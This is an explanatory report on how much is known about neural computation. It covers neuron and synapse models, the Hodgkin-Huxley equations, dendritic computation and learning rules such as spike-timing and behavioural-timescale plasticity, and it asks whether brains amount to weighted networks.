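# How much is known about how brains compute, and whether it is too early to say we know how they work

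## What it would mean to know how a brain computes

Neural computation is what a nervous system does between receiving a signal and acting on it, for example between light from a cup reaching the eye and a hand closing around the cup. Neuroscientists can describe many of the steps. They know in detail how a single nerve cell turns the signals it receives into electrical pulses, how some connections between cells strengthen or weaken with use, and how a few small circuits keep track of a direction or hold a memory. They have no agreed account of how such parts together produce perception, thought or most behaviour. Some people conclude that neuroscientists essentially understand the brain, and others that they know almost nothing about it. These two groups often mean different things by "knowing how it works".

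In this report, a system computes when it turns inputs into outputs by a process that carries information. In a brain, the inputs include light and sound, the outputs include movements, and the activity of nerve cells carries information from one to the other. Researchers dispute whether the word "computes" suits brains. Ehud Ahissar, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute interviewed for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), thinks it may mislead.

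### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It typically receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends them down one longer fibre, the axon. In most neurons of most animals, the axon carries brief electrical pulses called spikes, or action potentials. Spikes are all-or-nothing, meaning that a stronger input does not make them bigger, though it can produce more of them or make them come earlier. Neuroscientists therefore often summarise a neuron's activity as its firing rate, the number of spikes it produces per second. A neuron in the visual system might fire five times a second in the dark and fifty times a second when a bright edge crosses a particular patch of the view.

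A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike releases a substance that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows directly from cell to cell. The synaptic weight is a single number for how strongly one neuron's activity drives (positive) or suppresses (negative) another's.

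Microscope images don't directly show how strong a connection is, though. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, had to estimate the strength of connections in a worm from the size of its synapses. Technicians had cut the animal into very thin slices for the electron microscope, and Emmons added up the number of slices spanned by each synapse between two neurons. This total is a reasonable stand-in for a weight, but Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) caution in *Connectomes*, a review of wiring maps, that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights.

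Nervous systems differ enormously in size. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons (*Synchronization properties in C. elegans*) and roughly ten thousand synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in the brain of an adult female fruit fly. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in one laboratory strain of mouse, while an earlier count of a different strain found about 70 million.

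The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, and Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) adds roughly 100 trillion synapses. The neuron count is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, which can only place the true average between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, averaged about 67 billion. Goriely considers a range of 61 to 99 billion defensible, a difference equal to the neurons in about 270,000 fruit-fly brains. Roberto Lent, whose group counted the women's brains, still defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

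### The artificial unit

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units that borrow a little from this picture. Each unit computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the unit's inputs. The unit multiplies each input by its own weight, w₁, w₂ and so on, then adds up the results and a constant b, called the bias. A fixed function f converts this total into the output y. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

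A unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.2. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the unit puts out 0.7. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 1, the total falls to −0.8, so the output is zero. The inputs (x) resemble the firing rates of the sending neurons, the weights (w) resemble the strengths of the synapses, and the output (y) resembles the receiving neuron's firing rate, which also cannot drop below zero. Neuroscientists use a similar simplification when they model a brain cell as a point neuron, which has no spatial shape, adds its inputs at one place and responds to the total.

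In a network, the outputs of some units are the inputs of others. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough.

The units are usually arranged in layers. The program computes all the units in a layer together, from the finished outputs of the layer before, and only then moves on to the next layer. This is a clocked update, which the formula does not mention. A recurrent network, whose connections form loops, also updates step by step, with the outputs at one step feeding into all the units at the next. The steps have an order, but nothing in the formula gives them a duration. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades brain models partly on how they treat time, and it puts artificial networks of this kind at the bottom of that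 scale because they represent time either not at all or only as a "before" and an "after".

### Three ways to explain a cash register

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, used the example of a cash register to separate three questions about any system that handles information. Neuroscientists call these questions Marr's levels of analysis.

Marr called the explanation of what a system computes, and why, the computational level. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because it matches what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order in which goods reach the till doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price.

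The algorithmic level describes how a cash register represents numbers and the steps it uses to add numbers in that form. One register may keep prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first, and carry a one when a column passes nine. Another may convert the prices to binary, add them, and convert the total back to decimal for the receipt. Both produce the same total.

The level of implementation concerns what physically carries out the steps, such as toothed wheels in an old cash register or transistors in a new one. A child adding on paper may follow exactly the same steps as the wheels do, in quite different material.

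The answers constrain one another only loosely. You can know that a device adds without knowing how, and the same steps can run on wheels or on transistors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents Marr's scheme as the standard approach, though it has rivals. The psychologist John Anderson, for instance, proposed starting from an organism's goals and the structure of its environment, then asking what behaviour would be the best response.

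Artificial networks made of the same kind of unit can also solve the same task with different algorithms. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) discusses a small network that must sort four points into two classes, given each point's horizontal position, vertical position and depth. Points whose horizontal and vertical values match belong to one class and the rest belong to the other, so no weighted sum of those two values can separate the classes. Depth alone can separate them, by a margin that the experimenter sets. When the margin is wide, the trained network uses only depth and needs two units, but when it is narrow, the trained network has a separate unit for each of the four points.

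### Five things that "knowing how it works" can mean

Someone who claims to know how a brain works might mean that they can list its parts, predict its activity, control it, explain its algorithm, or build a working copy. People regularly manage one of these without another.

The worm is the clearest case of knowing a nervous system's parts without knowing how they work together. Researchers have had a description of its synapses for almost forty years, but Emmons reported in 2024 that the functions of 26 of its 46 classes of interneuron remained largely unknown. Interneurons sit between the sensory cells and the neurons that drive the muscles. Emmons used the wiring to suggest functions for most of the 26 classes, but these suggestions still need experimental tests.

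A model can predict a system's behavior accurately without explaining it. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, describes an example from astronomy. Using Newton's laws, Keyon Vafa and colleagues generated tens of millions of artificial orbits. They then taught a transformer, the type of artificial network behind current chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, but when they trained it further to give the gravitational forces behind the motion, its answers were nonsense, and the law of gravity they implied changed with the set of solar systems examined. The network had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for the orbits it had seen. A model of the brain could in principle predict recordings equally well without helping its users understand what the circuit does.

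Prediction is still useful as evidence. A correct explanation ought to predict, so a theory that predicts badly is doubtful. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict people's brain responses to films, gives this as one reason for holding the contest. Some neuroscientists would also accept the right kind of prediction as understanding. Arjun Bharioke, another of the scientists the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviewed, would count it as understanding if we could look at a group of neurons and guess correctly which of them will do what. Bharioke thinks the field still lacks even general rules for making such guesses.

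Control often follows from prediction. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model which reliably predicts a system can also control it. Whittington and Dorrell give an example in which researchers used artificial networks to design images that excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. They concede that people rarely know which algorithm such a network has learned, so the researchers could control the neurons without an explanation of how they compute. Laboratory work on living brains has a similar limit. Sarah Ruediger, one of nine neuroscientists quoted in Cashin-Garbutt's *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (2022), observed that researchers can record activity and interfere with it, but lack a formal description of what the network computes that would explain why the interference changes behaviour as it does.

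Ruediger thinks we lack an explanation of the brain's algorithm, meaning the steps it takes to get from input to output and the form in which it holds information along the way. We could have such an explanation without the other kinds of knowledge. For example, anyone who can do long addition knows the algorithm many cash registers use, but may not be able to name any of their parts.

For Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Centre, whom Cashin-Garbutt also quotes, building a brain is the litmus test of having understood one. How hard that test is depends on what the copy has to reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on one person's diary may imitate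 the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Even a perfect emulation of a brain might explain nothing about how it works. Zahid Padamsey of the University of Edinburgh argued this to Cashin-Garbutt by imagining a supercomputer that simulates every atom in a brain. The simulation would behave correctly, but its owners would understand the brain no better, because the model would have far too many parameters for anyone to grasp. Padamsey defines understanding as predicting a brain with as few parameters as possible.

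Which of these kinds of knowledge matters most is partly a question of taste, and neuroscientists' tastes vary. In *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020) asked 113 researchers to rate 251 of their own papers against twelve possible goals of a model, including realism about cells, realism about behaviour, mathematical simplicity and medical use. Interpretability had the highest average rating and clinical relevance the lowest, but ratings varied widely. The organisers recruited informally, through colleagues, mailing lists and Twitter, so the ranking deserves little weight. They also suggest that many disagreements about a model's merit are really about its purpose, and this applies equally to disagreements about whether anyone understands the brain.

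### The weighted-network claim

One answer to the question of how brains work is that a brain is simply a network of units joined by adjustable weights. This weighted-network claim can mean at least three things.

Read as a claim about composition, it means only that brains contain neurons joined by synapses of varying strength.

On the much stronger sufficiency reading, units and weights alone determine what a brain computes. Someone who had every weight in a particular brain, and a simple rule for each unit like the formula above, could work out the response to any input. The shape of the neurons, the exact timing of their spikes and the chemicals that drift between them would matter only to the extent that the weights already reflected them.

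The understanding reading is that we know how brains work because they are such networks. Someone could accept the sufficiency reading and still reject this one, because a person can have a complete model without insight, like the owner of Padamsey's supercomputer. Someone could also accept only the composition reading. Later sections test each reading against the evidence.

Whittington and Dorrell defend a position close to the sufficiency reading. They point to successful models of the cerebellum, of dopamine's role in learning, and of the sense of direction, which leave out dendrites, spike timing and much else and consist of "just point neurons and synaptic weights". From these successes they argue that few biological details limit which algorithms a brain can use. They add some details to the bare network, chiefly that firing rates cannot be negative and that spikes and strong synapses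 use energy. They allow for exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes, and describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". One reason for their caution is vision, where they say researchers do not know the algorithm and often cannot say what the task is.

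## How one neuron turns inputs into spikes

An artificial unit only passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed function. Judging how well this describes a neuron requires following a signal through a real cell, from the synapses to the spike.

A neuron's membrane separates two salt solutions, with more sodium outside the cell and more potassium inside. At rest, the voltage inside is typically about −70 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt) relative to the outside. An active excitatory synapse opens pores in the receiving cell's membrane. Positive ions flow in, and this synaptic current makes the voltage a little less negative. An inhibitory synapse pushes the voltage down, or lets the current from other synapses leak away. These small changes spread along the dendrites towards the cell body, fading as they go, and combine there. If the voltage near the start of the axon passes a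 threshold, often around −55 mV, the neuron fires a spike.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley explained

The spike is the best understood of these steps. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, explained it with experiments on the squid giant axon, which can be half a millimetre wide, enough to fit an electrode inside. They used a voltage clamp to change the voltage across the membrane suddenly, hold it at the new value and measure the current. They distinguished the sodium current from the potassium current by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with another substance.

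Raising the voltage made the membrane permeable to sodium quickly and briefly, and to potassium more slowly but for as long as the voltage stayed up. These two changes are enough to produce a spike. Sodium entering the cell raises the voltage, which lets in more sodium, and past a certain point this feedback sustains itself. Then the sodium permeability shuts off, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls.

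In modern notation, their equation for the voltage V of a patch of membrane is

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) − g_L (V − V_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter injects. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current with constant conductance. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and V_Na, V_K and V_L are the voltages at which those currents are zero. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change over time at rates that depend on the voltage.

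Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power of n because of the shape of their recordings. Potassium conductance rose after a delay when the voltage went up, but began to fall at once when the voltage came back down. That would happen if potassium could cross the membrane only at sites where four particles had all moved into place, because it would start to flow when the last particle arrived and stop as soon as any one of them left. If n is the share of particles in place, n⁴ is the share of sites with all four. In one axon, a voltage rise of 63 mV increased n from 0.32 to 0.89, and so n⁴ from about 1% to 63%. A fifth or sixth power would have fitted the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

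Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from voltage-clamp records, in which the apparatus holds the membrane's voltage fixed so that it cannot spike. Then they let the voltage in the equations vary freely, solved them in steps as short as a hundredth of a millisecond, and compared the results with real axons. The equations produced a spike of roughly the right height, shape and duration. For one axon they gave a conduction speed of 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. The calculated threshold was about 6 mV above rest, and the measured one about 8 mV. The equations also reproduced the refractory period, a short interval after a spike when a second shock has little or no effect, and the spike that an axon fires when released after being held below its resting voltage. However, the calculated peaks were too sharp, and the calculated exchange of potassium was too large, which they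 could not satisfactorily explain.

This counts as understanding by most of the standards in the previous section. The theory identifies the parts that matter and what each contributes, and it predicted behaviour that nobody had used to fit it. But Hodgkin and Huxley called the equations an empirical description, thought that quite different equations might have done as well, and said that the equations' success was no evidence for the moving particles. The electrical explanation came decades before anyone could describe the molecules. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a 2025 review, points out that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mention ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass. Direct evidence for those channels came in 1976, from recordings by Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann, and Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998,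 according to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*.

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that their equations, as they stood, applied only to the isolated squid axon, though they expected the same basic mechanism, with different constants, in other excitable tissues. Moreover, an axon only carries spikes and doesn't have to combine thousands of inputs.

### The integrate-and-fire neuron

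Many studies of networks don't need the details of the spike, only the time at which it occurs. The usual model for them is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, traces to a proposal by Louis Lapicque in 1907:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

Here I is the total input current and R is the membrane's resistance, so R I is the change in voltage that the current would eventually cause. The time constant τ sets how fast this change happens and how fast the voltage returns to V_rest when the input stops. When V reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

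The Gershman Lab gives example values of −70 mV for the resting voltage, −55 mV for the threshold and −80 mV for the reset. Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds. With a steady current for which R I is 20 mV, the voltage rises toward −50 mV, crosses the threshold and resets to −80 mV. This cycle repeats about every 18 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 56 spikes per second. With R I at 30 mV, the rate is about 102 spikes per second. At 14 mV, the voltage levels off at −56 mV, just below the threshold, and the neuron never fires.

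The model has no spike shape and no dendrites. EPFL's textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* lists other features of real neurons that it misses, including adaptation (many neurons slow their firing under a constant input), bursts of spikes, firing on release from inhibition, and changes in the membrane after each spike. The textbook also lists shunting inhibition, in which an inhibitory synapse opens a leak that weakens other inputs. In the equation above, inhibition can only subtract a fixed amount from I. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations capture some of these features. An integrate-and-fire neuron released from below rest drifts back up to rest without firing. It also fires if the current gets strong enough, however slowly the current rises, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's membrane does not fire if the rise is slow enough.

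Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, nevertheless argue that one can study coding and computation without modelling every ion flow. Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021), showed how close the integrate-and-fire model is to an artificial unit. They trained a network with a single hidden unit, between the inputs and the output, to copy an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. The unit had a separate weight for each synapse at each of the preceding 80 milliseconds, and it predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly. The learned weights faded for earlier inputs, at exactly the rate set by τ.

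### Dendrites as active parts

Real dendrites are long, and a passive signal fades along them. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cerebral cortex, in slices of human brain tissue. A steady voltage change in the dendrite shrank to about 37% of its size over every 0.195 mm. These cells' longest dendrites are roughly 0.8 mm long, so at that rate less than 2% of a signal from the far end would reach the cell body.

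But dendrites also contain channels that open when the voltage rises, as the axon does, so a strong enough local input can set off a spike in one branch. There are several kinds of dendritic spike, which involve different channels. One kind depends on the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. At the resting voltage, magnesium ions block this receptor's pore. It passes current only when glutamate is present and the membrane around it is already less negative than at rest, usually because neighbouring synapses are active too. Its current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the neighbours need not be active at exactly the same moment.

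Several synapses on one branch can therefore have an effect that the same number scattered over the tree cannot. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a deliberately simplified example of a neuron with two branches and three inputs on each. With no input, the neuron has a 6% chance of firing. Activating all three inputs on one branch raises the chance to 46%, but activating three inputs spread across the two branches leaves it at 6%. Activating all six raises it to 86%. Placement matters because each branch responds to its own inputs before the cell body adds anything up.

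### A problem that defeats a point neuron

The standard test case for this sort of computation is exclusive or (XOR), in which a neuron with two inputs should fire only when exactly one of them is active. The four-point sorting problem in the previous section was a version of XOR with a third measurement added.

A point neuron cannot fire when exactly one of two inputs is active and stay silent otherwise. Suppose it gives the inputs weights w₁ and w₂ and fires when the total weight of the active inputs reaches a threshold θ. Staying silent when neither input is active requires θ > 0. Firing for either input alone requires w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ. But staying silent when both inputs are active requires w₁ + w₂ < θ, which is a contradiction. The usual solution is to add a layer of units.

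The same arithmetic applies if we turn Dehghani's two-branch neuron into a firm rule, so that it fires when all three inputs on one branch are active but not when three active inputs are spread across both. For a point neuron to fire for each full branch, the weights of inputs 1, 2 and 3 must add up to at least the threshold θ, and so must those of 4, 5 and 6, so all six add up to at least 2θ. If we divide the six inputs into two trios that each span both branches, such as 1, 2, 4 and 3, 5, 6, at least one trio must also reach θ, so the point neuron will fire for it and break the rule.

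A neuron can also compute XOR if its dendrite responds less to two active inputs than to one. For example, if one active input produces a dendritic response of 1 and two produce 0.3, a cell body with a threshold of 0.5 fires for one input but not for two.

Gidon and colleagues found dendrites with this kind of response. In tissue removed during operations on patients with epilepsy or tumours, they placed one electrode in the cell body and another in the dendrite. Current injected into the dendrite set off a kind of calcium spike that nobody had described before. Cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, stopped these spikes, but a drug that blocks sodium channels did not. Unlike the all-or-nothing spikes of the axon, these calcium spikes were largest when the current just reached their threshold, and a current about 40% stronger typically reduced their size by more than half. In one cell, dendritic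 currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere) made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

The XOR result comes from a computer model, although popular accounts often describe it as a single human neuron solving XOR. In living cells, the researchers varied the strength of one injected current and did not present two separate inputs. They then gave the model neuron the measured dendritic response and two input pathways of 25 synapses each. Either pathway alone triggered a full calcium spike in the model dendrite, and both together triggered a much weaker one. The dendrite therefore computed XOR, but the model's cell body fired for either input or both, which is plain "or". In the recordings, dendritic calcium spikes made the cell body fire in only 17 of 37 cells. In 4 of the 12 cells where such spikes came repeatedly and reached the cell body, a stronger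 dendritic current reduced the neuron's firing, so the effect can reach the output, at least sometimes.

When both pathways were active in the model, adding 20 inhibitory synapses to the same part of the dendrite restored the calcium spike, because inhibition brought the total input back towards the level at which the dendrite responds best. A weighted sum would not predict this, because the effect of an inhibitory synapse depended on what else was active, and no single negative weight could describe it.

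Later work on human neurons has not settled how special these dendrites are. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, found that the same class of human neuron can also produce NMDA spikes, but much less readily than rodent neurons, which they attributed to human dendrites being wider. Human dendrites were thus more excitable than rodent ones for the kind of spike Gidon and colleagues studied and less excitable for this one, which is a reason not to call them simply more powerful. Szöts, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals in human cortical layer*, recorded from 43 such neurons and followed the calcium signal that runs back into the dendrite after the cell body fires. It peaked close to the cell body and then declined, much as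 in rodents. This signal differs from the calcium spikes that start in the dendrite, so the study neither confirms nor undermines Gidon and colleagues' 2020 finding.

### How large a network it takes to copy one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's overall complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They copied the integrate-and-fire neuron with one unit, then turned to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, with a reconstructed dendritic tree and a dozen types of ion channel. They fed the simulated neuron random input equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active about once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active about four times a second. Then they trained networks to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond.

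Fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, did not fit well. A network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer, where each channel applies one set of weights repeatedly along the time axis, did. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it ranked them correctly about 99% of the time. That figure makes the predictions look better than they are in practice, because the simulated neuron spiked only about once in a thousand milliseconds. At the threshold the researchers used to convert predictions into spikes, 0.2% of the silent milliseconds counted as false alarms, or about two for every real spike. Some of these will be correct spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, so the researchers also compared the timing of the two spike trains directly.

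They then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and increased the input to keep the neuron firing at the same rate. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did as well as the seven-layer network had, so most of the extra depth was due to this one receptor. Even without the receptors, the neuron did not behave like a point neuron, because the single unit that had copied the integrate-and-fire model failed to copy it. With the receptors in place, inputs to the far end of the neuron's longest dendrite helped the network predict when the cell would fire, but without them those inputs received weights of almost zero.

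The researchers call seven layers an upper bound. A smaller network might do the job, but their training did not find one, and they tried only two types of architecture. The network also copied a simulation of a neuron, so it inherited the simulation's assumptions about where the channels are and how strong they are. The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is more reliable than the number seven, because both versions went through much the same procedure.

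### Does the brain use what dendrites can do?

A neuron's complicated response to artificial input doesn't show that the brain relies on that complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues used random input spread evenly over the dendrites, so their network may have had to reproduce responses that never arise in a living animal. The simulation could also underestimate the complexity. If neighbouring synapses in a real brain tend to be active together, NMDA spikes would be more common there than in the simulation.

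Gidon and colleagues studied slices of tissue outside a working brain. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that it remained unknown how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. Other groups had recorded dendritic spikes in living rodents, often without any firing at the cell body. It is harder to tell whether these spikes change which inputs make a neuron fire during ordinary behaviour. Whittington and Dorrell expect dendrites to have little influence on the brain's algorithms in most cases known so far, a view discussed in the section on artificial networks.

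The best evidence for their view comes from recordings of many neurons at once. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, predicted each recorded neuron's activity from the others with a model that uses the effect of each input separately and assumes nothing about combinations of inputs. The model is equivalent to an artificial unit whose output is a probability of firing. Across several brain regions and species, these models explained most of the variability, including more than 90% in the mouse recordings and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*.

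In a reply to this result, Dehghani accepts that the simple model works but disputes what that shows about the underlying machinery. In the two-branch neuron described above, a model that adds up separate effects captures only 55% of the available information about firing when its inputs are the individual synapses. It captures 81% when given a summary of each branch, and 99% when given a single value at the cell body. The neuron is the same in all three cases, but the summaries already include the computation done in the branches, so what remains to be explained looks simple. Likewise, anyone who recorded the output of an XOR dendrite, but not its two inputs, would find that the cell body follows that output in a simple way.

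Part of this argument does not apply to Lynn's result. Dehghani's percentages measure the share of the *available* information that a simple model captures, which can be high merely because a coarse recording has lost most of the information. As Dehghani acknowledges, Lynn's figures instead measure the share of a neuron's *total* variability that a model explains, so losing information would lower them. A simple model that explains 90% of that variability therefore predicts the neuron's activity well.

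Lynn's models use weights fitted to the recorded activity, though, and these need not match the strengths of the synapses. The weights describe which recorded neurons tend to be active together, and may already include the effects of the dendrites. Lynn reports that they recover known features of synaptic connections, which suggests that the two are related. But the sufficiency reading would require a calculation that starts from the synaptic weights instead.

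## What synapses do, and how brains learn

A calculation that starts from the synaptic weights needs one fixed number for each connection. But a real synapse's response varies from one spike to the next, and its average response depends on how active the synapse has been in the past second or so.

### What a single weight leaves out

The sending side of a chemical synapse stores its transmitter in small packets called vesicles, which wait at release sites. When a spike arrives, calcium flows in, and each site may release a vesicle. In the simplest model, each of N sites releases one vesicle with probability p, independently of the others, and each vesicle changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the same amount q. The average response is then Npq, and its standard deviation is q√(Np(1 − p)).

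If a connection has 5 release sites, each with a 0.5 probability of releasing a vesicle, and each vesicle produces a 0.2 mV response, then a spike releases 2.5 vesicles on average and the mean response is 0.5 mV. The standard deviation is about 0.22 mV, nearly half the mean. About 3% of spikes (0.5⁵, or 1 in 32) release nothing, so the receiving neuron gets no signal.

Much of this randomness cancels out when many inputs arrive together. If ten such connections are active at once and their effects add up, the response averages 5 mV with a standard deviation of about 0.7 mV, which is 14% of the mean, compared with 45% for a single connection. Giving each connection a weight equal to its average response describes the combined response quite well.

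A single weight describes a connection less well during rapid trains of spikes. If a second spike reaches the same connection before any site has refilled, half the sites are empty on average, so the mean response falls to 0.25 mV. Neuroscientists call this short-term depression. The opposite, facilitation, happens when calcium left over from one spike makes release more likely at the next. A connection with 25 sites, a release probability of 0.1 and the same 0.2 mV per vesicle also has a mean response of 0.5 mV to a single spike, so it has the same weight. But the first spike empties only about a tenth of its sites, and if leftover calcium doubles the release probability, the second response averages 0.9 mV. The first connection therefore mostly passes on the start of a burst, while the second mostly passes on the later spikes. Modellers can write equations for this, but each connection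 then needs several numbers instead of one.

Some neurons release more than one transmitter. Certain dopamine neurons, for example, also release glutamate. Glutamate acts within milliseconds, while dopamine works more slowly by changing how the receiving cell responds to other inputs. A single positive or negative number cannot describe both effects. Neurons can also switch from one transmitter to another, according to *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*.

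*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to compare the timed, random release of transmitter with multiplying two numbers. Modern AI is nevertheless based on that multiplication, so a network can be useful without the timing and randomness. But a list of average weights leaves them out, so it is an incomplete description of a particular brain.

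### Rules for changing a synapse

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. A simple version of the rule is Δw = ηxy, where Δw is the change in the connection's strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η sets the speed of learning.

In 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo published the classic evidence that activity can strengthen synapses. In anaesthetised rabbits, they gave bursts of electrical pulses to a pathway into the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals need for remembering places and events. Afterwards, a single pulse to the same pathway produced a larger response, and the increase lasted for hours. This is called long-term potentiation. Later work found long-term depression, a lasting decrease in the response. At many synapses, the NMDA receptor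 detects when the sending and receiving neurons are both active, because it lets calcium in only then.

Hebb's rule on its own would run out of control, since a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. Something also has to weaken synapses. In the late 1990s, Henry Markram and colleagues, working with slices of rat cortex, and Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo, working with cultured hippocampal neurons, controlled when the neurons on each side of a synapse fired. The synapse grew stronger if the sending neuron fired shortly before the receiving one and weaker if the order was reversed. The usual formula for this spike-timing-dependent plasticity is

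Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. If A₊ is 1% and τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by 0.61% and a gap of 40 milliseconds by 0.14%. A gap of one second has almost no effect.

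This is a problem, because animals routinely learn about events that are seconds apart, sometimes after one experience. Experiments on place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot (the cell's place field), revealed a learning rule that works over seconds. Researchers injected a strong current into one neuron while a mouse ran on a treadmill, causing a plateau potential, a large and long-lasting rise in voltage. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, one plateau was enough to give the neuron a place field covering where the mouse had been within a few seconds before or after the plateau. A second plateau nearby moved the field to the new place, while one far away gave the neuron an additional field.

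Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* summarises recordings in slices, which confirmed that a plateau strengthens excitatory synapses active within seconds of it. Plateaus also occur naturally, with the help of input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* stresses that the change depends on when the sending neuron was active relative to the plateau, not on the order in which the two neurons spike, so this is not a slower version of spike-timing plasticity. A weight can therefore change for reasons that can't be seen in the activity of the two neurons' axons.

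The rule also applies to things other than places. In *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the hippocampus creates non-spatial representations during learning*, researchers watched hippocampal neurons while mice did a memory task with odours. They saw plateau-like events followed by stable responses to one odour, most often on the first day of learning. They could also create such responses by strongly stimulating single neurons with light, after genetically modifying the neurons to be light-sensitive (optogenetics).

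It's still unclear how much of learning works this way. Many place cells already fire the first time an animal passes through their place field, as *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* points out, so they may not need a plateau. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, published in September 2026, lists as open questions whether the rule operates outside the part of the hippocampus where researchers found it, and which molecules keep a record of recent input for several seconds. The various learning rules may share a mechanism. According to the calcium control hypothesis, a moderate rise in calcium at a synapse weakens it and a large rise strengthens it. *The calcitron* uses this principle to reproduce many learning rules in a single model neuron, but that doesn't show which rule a given synapse follows.

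### The credit assignment problem

These rules describe how a synapse changes, but not how the changes add up to better performance. When a tennis player serves into the net, a vast number of synapses contributed to the movement. Some should become stronger and others weaker, and most should probably stay as they are. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each synapse contributed to the error.

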